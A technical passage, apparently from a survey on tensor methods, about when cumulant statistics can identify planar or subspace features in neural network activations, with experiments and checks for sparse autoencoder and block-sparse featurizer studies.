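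An experiment to find the required sample size would run the complete method on sample sizes from about $10^3$ to $10^7$, in steps of about a factor of three, with at least 20 new datasets at each size. It would then match the recovered planes to the true ones to minimize the total error, and measure the principal angles within each pair. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a line in one plane and a line in the other, and the second is the angle between the directions perpendicular to those lines within each plane. If $U$ and $V$ are orthonormal bases of the two planes, the singular values of $U^{\mathsf T}V$ are the cosines of these angles. For very small angles, it is more accurate to use the sines, which are the singular values of $V - UU^{\mathsf T}V$.

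The larger angle is the better one to plot, because two mismatched planes can share a line by chance, which makes the smaller angle zero. A useful graph shows the median and 90th percentile of the larger angle across planes and datasets against $N$, with both axes logarithmic. For small $N$, the curves should stay near the level that random planes would give after the same matching. Once the method begins to work, they should fall with a slope of $-1/2$, so four times as many observations halve the angle. Ribot and colleagues found this slope in simulations of square mixtures with light-tailed sources. The graph also shows the sample size needed to reach a target such as 5 degrees.

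Running the method on the exact cumulant tensor, computed from the known planes and source distributions, separates sampling error from other causes of failure. If the method still fails, the cause is the algorithm or a lack of identifiability, and more data will not help. If it succeeds, but the log-log plot of error against sample size has a slope shallower than $-1/2$ at the largest sample sizes, heavy tails are a likely cause.

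Random planes are usually better conditioned than real ones, so after fitting real data, it is worth repeating the simulation with the fitted planes planted and the same number of samples as the real dataset. If the method cannot recover those planes from data that follow the model exactly, the original fit is not reliable evidence for them.

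## Applying the bounds to neural network activations

Each layer of a language model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or part of a word). In GPT-2 Small, a model that interpretability researchers often study, this vector has 768 dimensions. Activations seem to represent many thousands of features of the text, such as its topic or grammar, so the features must share dimensions.

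The simplest account is the superposition hypothesis, in which each feature has its own direction, the directions are nearly perpendicular, and only a few features are active at once. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives two reasons why this is possible. First, the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Second, if all $m$ feature directions are known and only $s$ features are active, about $s\log(m/s)$ dimensions are enough to identify the active ones. For 20 active features out of a million, this is about 216 dimensions, ignoring a constant factor.

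In the subspace version of the hypothesis, a feature has several dimensions. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) models an activation as a sum of a few points, each from a different manifold (a curved set) that lies in its own low-dimensional subspace. For example, the orientation of a curve in an image could correspond to a position on a closed loop. This is the subspace model with most sources equal to zero for any given activation, and it is overcomplete if the dimensions of the subspaces add up to more than 768.

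### What the counts allow

If GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional activations were an exact linear mixture of independent planar features in generic positions, their fourth-order cumulants would determine every plane, for up to about 9.5 million planes.

Almost any fourth-order tensor of this size, whatever produced it, is a sum of about 9.5 million such blocks if complex numbers are allowed, so such a decomposition is no evidence that the network has millions of planar features. A close fit with far fewer blocks would be much more informative. For example, 8,192 planes have about 12.6 million parameters, while the tensor has 14.6 billion distinct entries, so they would almost never fit an arbitrary tensor.

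The count also does not imply that anyone could find the planes. The block version of the subspace power method works only up to about 98,000 planes, and estimating the tensor requires well over $n^2 \approx 590{,}000$ observations.

In practice, the fourth-order limit will rarely rule out a claim. A dictionary of 16,384 directions, a common size for GPT-2 Small, has enough for 8,192 planes, less than a thousandth of the limit. The covariance limits are much tighter, because an overcomplete mixture of planes would need hundreds of conditions, such as different categories of text.

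### Features that occur together

Independence between groups is probably the least realistic assumption. Most research on features uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained to approximate each activation by combining a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Levine notes that activations violate the assumptions of classical theorems about such dictionaries because features occur together. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found 114,762 parent-child pairs in an SAE with 131,072 features, including a chain from music to jazz to John Coltrane.

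Such co-occurrence has a large effect on cumulants. Take two features that are each active in a fraction $p$ of tokens, with values $\pm1$ and independent random signs, and suppose both are active in a fraction $q$. Their covariance is zero, but

$$\kappa(s_1,s_1,s_2,s_2) = q - p^2, \qquad \kappa_4(s_1) = \kappa_4(s_2) = p - 3p^2 .$$

For rare features, the ratio of the cross-cumulant to each feature's own cumulant is close to $q/p$, the share of one feature's activations in which the other is also active. If each feature is active in 1 per cent of tokens and half of those activations coincide, the cross-cumulant is 0.0049 and each feature's own cumulant is 0.0097.

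Subspace analysis would put these two features in one plane, since they are dependent. If the second also occurs with a third, all three belong to one three-dimensional source. In language, such chains could link nearly all features, and the only exact grouping would then be a single source that fills the whole space. Any useful grouping therefore has to ignore weak dependence, and the uniqueness theorems do not provide a threshold for what counts as weak.

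Blocks do help with hierarchies. Suppose a parent feature $z_1$ is active whenever its child $z_2$ is, and neither is ever negative. Peng and colleagues use the identity

$$z_1a_1 + z_2a_2 = (z_1 + \lambda z_2)\,a_1 + z_2\,(a_2 - \lambda a_1), \qquad \lambda \ge 0 .$$

Both sides have the same number of active features on every input, so neither sparsity nor non-negativity determines the child's direction. But the two directions span the same plane on both sides.

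Another approach is to assume something weaker than independence. Ribot and colleagues showed that pairwise mean independence is the weakest condition that keeps a square mixture generically identifiable. For 768 sources, the fourth-order cumulant tensor has 14.6 billion distinct entries. Independence sets all but 768 of them to zero, while pairwise mean independence sets only 589,056 to zero.

The two features with random signs satisfy this condition however often they occur together. A nonnegative parent and child violate it, because observing the child raises the expected value of the parent. The theorem also doesn't cover overcomplete mixtures. With 11 sources and 10 measurements, a source tensor with the required zeros still has 891 free entries, while the measured tensor has only 715, so almost any mixing matrix should fit.

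There is some evidence that networks contain separate groups of features. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) describes a toy network trained to store 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features formed two independent groups of 20, with at most one feature active per group. The network stored the two groups in orthogonal subspaces and superposed features only within a group.

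One method for real networks searches for a rotation that brings each activation close to its nearest neighbour within every subspace. It was tested on GPT-2 Small by replacing the part of an activation in one subspace and measuring how the effect varied between subspaces. Across five tests based on known circuits, the average concentration score was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best of five baselines. A higher score means fewer subspaces account for the effect. However, the method divides the space into perpendicular subspaces, so their dimensions can't add up to more than the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small's activations.

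### Features in regular arrangements

The counts also assume generic positions, but this assumption can fail in small networks. Levine describes a toy model by Elhage and colleagues in which features form regular shapes, including opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons.

Two opposite directions are collinear, so under the ICA model even the full distribution cannot separate their sources. If five features form a pentagon, are independent and have the same distribution, their third-order cumulants cancel and their fourth-order cumulants are the same in every direction of the plane. The first cumulant that can reveal the pentagon's orientation is the fifth, or the tenth if the sources are symmetric. At order four, only the plane is identifiable, as with the circle and the three features.

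SAEs can also create groups of coplanar directions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that the standard SAE objective is lower when the dictionary has extra directions inside a multidimensional feature's subspace than when it has only a basis for that subspace. A large dictionary may therefore contain many directions that lie in a few planes, which makes them far from generic.

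Some clustering may disappear in larger dictionaries. Peng and colleagues compared SAE directions for words beginning with "a" followed by a particular second letter. The median cosine similarity between these directions was 0.144 in an SAE with about 32,000 features, but 0.008 in one with 131,072. They propose that smaller SAEs add the direction for "begins with a" to each of the more specific directions. The same clustering can therefore come from the network or from a dictionary that is too small.

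For a particular set of planes, one can test the position assumption by checking whether the blocks' tangent spaces are independent, or by applying Kileel and Pereira's conditions.

### Non-zero cumulants

The evidence for non-zero cumulants is better. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) ran ICA on activations from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They measured excess kurtosis at every layer, using a million tokens per model, and found that it was close to zero along random directions, higher along SAE directions and highest along ICA directions.

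Features can have large cumulants even when kurtosis along random directions is near zero. Suppose there are 16,384 independent features of equal strength, with random directions in 768 dimensions. The next table compares the cumulant of one feature along its own direction with the total contribution of all the others.

| Order of the cumulant | Contribution of the other features, relative to the feature itself |
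|---|---:|
| 2 | 21 |
| 4 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.0005 |

Along a given feature's direction, the other features contribute most of the variance but little to the higher cumulants. Excess kurtosis is the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance, so it can be small even if the feature is very sparse.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that SAE features that reappear reliably between training runs are active in 0.44 per cent of tokens on average. A source that takes the values $\pm1$ at this frequency and is otherwise zero has an excess kurtosis of 224. In the model with 16,384 equal features, the excess kurtosis would be about 0.5 along a feature's direction and 0.04 along a random one, and it could not exceed about 17 along any direction.

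Four ICA components that Liu and Han describe in detail have excess kurtosis between 23 and 298, so some features must be much stronger or rarer than in this simple model. ICA can return at most 768 directions, and it probably finds these exceptional features first. Its success suggests that strong non-Gaussian features exist, but we can infer little from it about how many weaker ones there are.

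The components are often interpretable. Liu and Han examined 150 randomly chosen components and labeled 142 of them, 127 with high confidence. One component responded strongly to "after" in "after I finished my homework" but hardly at all when they replaced "after" with "when".

Cumulants can also describe a layer without identifying its features. *Probing Geometry of Next Token Prediction Using Cumulant Expansion* (2025) reports that higher-order cumulants increase in later layers and vary strongly for structured prompts but much less for shuffled ones.

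### Linearity and approximation error

The identifiability theorems require an exact linear mixture, possibly with Gaussian noise, but learned dictionaries leave part of each activation unexplained. Fel and colleagues tested how much error is acceptable in DINOv3, an image model, by making its activations less precise. Performance on classification and segmentation hardly fell as long as the approximation explained at least 80 per cent of the variance, but depth estimation required about 90 per cent. Errors harmless to these tasks could still disrupt a cumulant decomposition, because the unexplained 10 or 20 per cent may not be Gaussian.

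Preprocessing can also break linearity. ICA often failed to converge on raw activations, so Liu and Han first divided each activation by its length. With a million tokens from GPT-2 Small and the standard stopping rule, ICA then converged on eight of the twelve layers instead of two. But the divisor depends on all the active features, so the normalised vectors are not a linear mixture of independent sources, even if the original ones were.

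Each activation may also come from a single region instead of being a sum of sources. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption and fits up to 32,000 Gaussian regions to activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Each region has its own centre and a ten-dimensional subspace of variation. The model works well for steering the networks' behaviour, and in most settings its centres outperformed SAE features. Because it does not treat activations as sums, the bounds for sums of independent subspace sources do not apply to it.

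### How many dimensions a feature has

The bounds assume a known subspace dimension $L$, but nobody knows $L$ in advance for a network. Shafran and colleagues set it to ten as a practical compromise. Huang and Hahn start with small subspaces and merge two whenever the mutual information between them exceeds a threshold.

Fel and colleagues estimated the dimension from the data by giving each feature in DINOv3 up to 16 dimensions and measuring how many it used appreciably. The average levelled off between two and four, at about three. For features with three dimensions and $n = 768$, the fourth-order tensor determines about 6.3 million subspaces, so a moderate error in $L$ matters little for the count.

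It matters more for interpreting an individual feature. In InceptionV1, an older image model, individual neurons and SAE features each respond to curves in only a narrow range of orientations. Fel and colleagues found a single block that covers all orientations. Orientation is one angle, so the block's activations form a one-dimensional loop, but the loop needs about six linear dimensions. Three planes account for 89 per cent of the block's variance, and the activation goes round once in the first, twice in the second and three times in the third as the curve makes a full turn. A method that looks for planes could therefore report three features where there is only one.

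Peng and colleagues favour one-dimensional features even in such cases. They show that correlated one-dimensional features are enough to produce manifold structure, and that small sets of SAE features recover manifolds of dates and colours. Both descriptions can give the same subspace, since correlated features form one dependent source, but they differ on whether particular directions inside it are meaningful.

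### Block-sparse featurizers

In practice, researchers look for subspaces by training models to reconstruct activations, without estimating a cumulant tensor. Fel and colleagues introduce three block-sparse featurizers, which work like SAEs but switch groups of directions on and off together. Each model computes a vector of $b$ coefficients for every block and selects blocks by the length of this vector. Rotating the basis inside a block leaves the length unchanged, so the selection depends on the subspace, not its axes. Two of the models keep only the $k$ strongest blocks, while the third shrinks every block and removes the weak ones.

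They derive the approach from a prior in which each block is independently zero with probability $1-\pi$ and otherwise uniformly distributed in a ball. If the subspaces are known and the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, the most probable coefficients minimise half the squared reconstruction error plus a fixed cost for every active block,

$$\sigma^2\log\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,V\right),$$

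where $V$ is the volume of the ball. This justifies counting blocks instead of individual directions. It does not prove that training finds the right subspaces, since the derivation takes them as given.

Fel and colleagues tested recovery on synthetic data made by adding points from known lines, circles, spheres and other manifolds. They matched each true source to a learned block and measured how much of the source's variance the block explained. The block-sparse models averaged $R^2$ values between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the 0.99 of an oracle. A standard SAE scored about 0.53 because it divided each multidimensional source among several features. Shafran and colleagues' region model scored 0.38, but adding up its subspaces' contributions raised this to 0.88.

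On DINOv3, where the true features are unknown, Fel and colleagues compared how many bits each model needs to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. One advantage of blocks is that specifying which ones are active takes fewer bits. Choosing 64 of 32,768 separate directions takes about 664 bits, while choosing 16 of 8,192 blocks of four directions takes about 164.

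Shorter descriptions do not prove that the blocks are the network's own features, so a comparison with known causes is useful. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve objects under a moving light source and found one block whose strength followed the scene's brightness on every object, and another whose strength followed the amount of shadow. These results are for images, and Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would be a poor match for language or video.

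### Sparsity in place of independence

In these models, sparsity rules out alternative mixing matrices, as independence does in ICA. Suppose planes 1 and 2 are active in some observations and planes 1 and 3 in others. Each group of observations spans a four-dimensional subspace. In 768 dimensions, the two subspaces generically share only plane 1, so their intersection recovers it. The argument works even if planes 1 and 2 usually occur together, as long as they sometimes occur apart.

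*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar assumption for single directions. For every feature, the data must include two sets of active features that have only that feature in common. The proof also requires combinations of active directions to be well conditioned and the reconstruction error to stay below a fixed bound on every input. If two features always occur together, intersections can still recover the plane that contains both but cannot separate them.

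Uniqueness also requires that no activation have two sparse descriptions. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a condition in terms of the spark, the smallest number of linearly dependent columns in the dictionary. If the spark exceeds $2k$, no activation has two descriptions with at most $k$ features each. A generic dictionary in 768 dimensions has spark 769, so the condition allows up to 384 features, or 192 planes, to be active at once. But three directions in one plane reduce the spark to three, and the condition then allows only one active feature, unless we treat the plane as a block.

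Theorems about SAE training are more limited. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, proved what they believe is the first recovery guarantee for an SAE training algorithm. Their model of the data allows more features than dimensions and assumes sparse, non-negative coefficients. The theorem covers single directions, so it doesn't guarantee that a block-sparse featurizer recovers planes.

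### When learned features persist

Peng and colleagues ask which features an SAE should learn when it has far fewer features than the network does. They assume that each activation can be described exactly by at most $K$ of $M$ directions, called atomic features, and that any $2K$ of these directions are well conditioned. They prove a strong form of uniqueness, in which any exact description with fewer than $M$ directions must use at least $2K$ of them on some inputs.

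The theorem assumes that the possible inputs include every combination of $K$ features, with enough variation in their strengths. With 16,384 features and 64 active at a time, there are about $10^{180}$ combinations, so any dataset could contain only a tiny fraction of them.

A second theorem has more realistic requirements and covers approximate dictionaries. For every pair of features, each must sometimes occur without the other, and the number of active features must be set correctly. For a dictionary of size $m$, let $T(m)$ be the total frequency of all features beyond the $m$ most common. The theorem guarantees recovery of every feature whose frequency is at least a constant times $T(m)$. A larger dictionary should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones.

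The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $1/i^2$, a dictionary with $m = 131{,}072$ entries is guaranteed to recover on the order of $\sqrt m \approx 362$ features. Peng and colleagues found much better recovery in simulations.

They tested the prediction on two text embedding models, which represent a whole text as one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70 per cent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE. Between 26 and 59 per cent of directions matched between SAEs trained on different datasets, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal components. In some hierarchies, the parent feature disappeared in medium-sized SAEs and returned in larger ones. This effect vanished when the smaller SAEs could use more active features, so it may have been caused by setting that limit too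 low.

Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, changing only the random seed. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly all runs, and a smaller group in almost none.

The unstable features together spanned much the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that many of them form different bases for a shared subspace. Their synthetic experiment supports this, because SAEs trained on low-rank features recovered the subspace but not the individual directions. In GPT-2 Small, the effective rank of the unstable features was between 59 and 65 per cent of the model's 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500. This is evidence for one large reproducible subspace, but it does not show that the subspace consists of particular planes.

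### Tensor methods in current use

In other uses of tensor decompositions in language models, a block term need not represent a source. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) warns that an unconstrained block term decomposition can't be interpreted as a probabilistic model and is only a flexible way to parameterise a tensor. The blocks of a cumulant tensor have a probabilistic interpretation only because the sources are independent.

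*Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability* (2025) proposes decomposing the weights of an SAE. The SAE's feature vectors could then share components. For example, the features for red and blue might share a component for colour. This could reveal relationships between features that the SAE has already learned, but it would not show whether the activations determine those features.

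### Checking a claim to have found subspaces

The following checks apply to any method that claims to have recovered subspaces from activations.

1. Compare the number of subspaces with the limit for the statistic used. For covariances, count the conditions that change the features' strengths in different ways. For cumulants, compare the number of fitted parameters with the number of tensor entries, because a model with nearly as many parameters as entries can fit almost anything. A block-sparse featurizer uses neither statistic, so ask instead whether its features sometimes occur apart and whether the active subspaces are well conditioned.

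2. Repeat the fit with different random seeds and on separate datasets. Agreement between seeds shows only that the method is consistent on that dataset. It is also worth fitting a network with random weights, since Gerasimov and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on such networks still produced features with plausible interpretations.

3. Compare whole subspaces using principal angles. Many SAE studies count two directions as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of 46 degrees. Report the largest angle between matched subspaces and compare it with a random baseline. Two random planes in 768 dimensions typically have principal angles of about 86 and 89 degrees. Since activations do not fill the space evenly, a fairer baseline draws random planes from the directions in which the activations vary most.

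4. Add known subspaces to the real activations and see whether the method finds them. The planted sources should match the claimed features in strength, dimension and frequency. Unlike a fully synthetic test, this keeps the real features' co-occurrence and the non-Gaussian part of the error. Some planted sources should also occur together with existing features. Report which of them the method misses as well as the average score, because, as *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) points out, no current metric distinguishes omitting a redundant factor from omitting an informative one.

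5. Test what is inside each subspace using a statistic that the fit did not use. For a plane found at order four, estimate the sixth-order cumulant within the plane to distinguish a circular feature from three separate ones. Interference should be small at this order if the other features have similar strengths and nearly random directions. The estimate still needs enough observations in which the feature is active, which takes a lot of text if the feature is rare.
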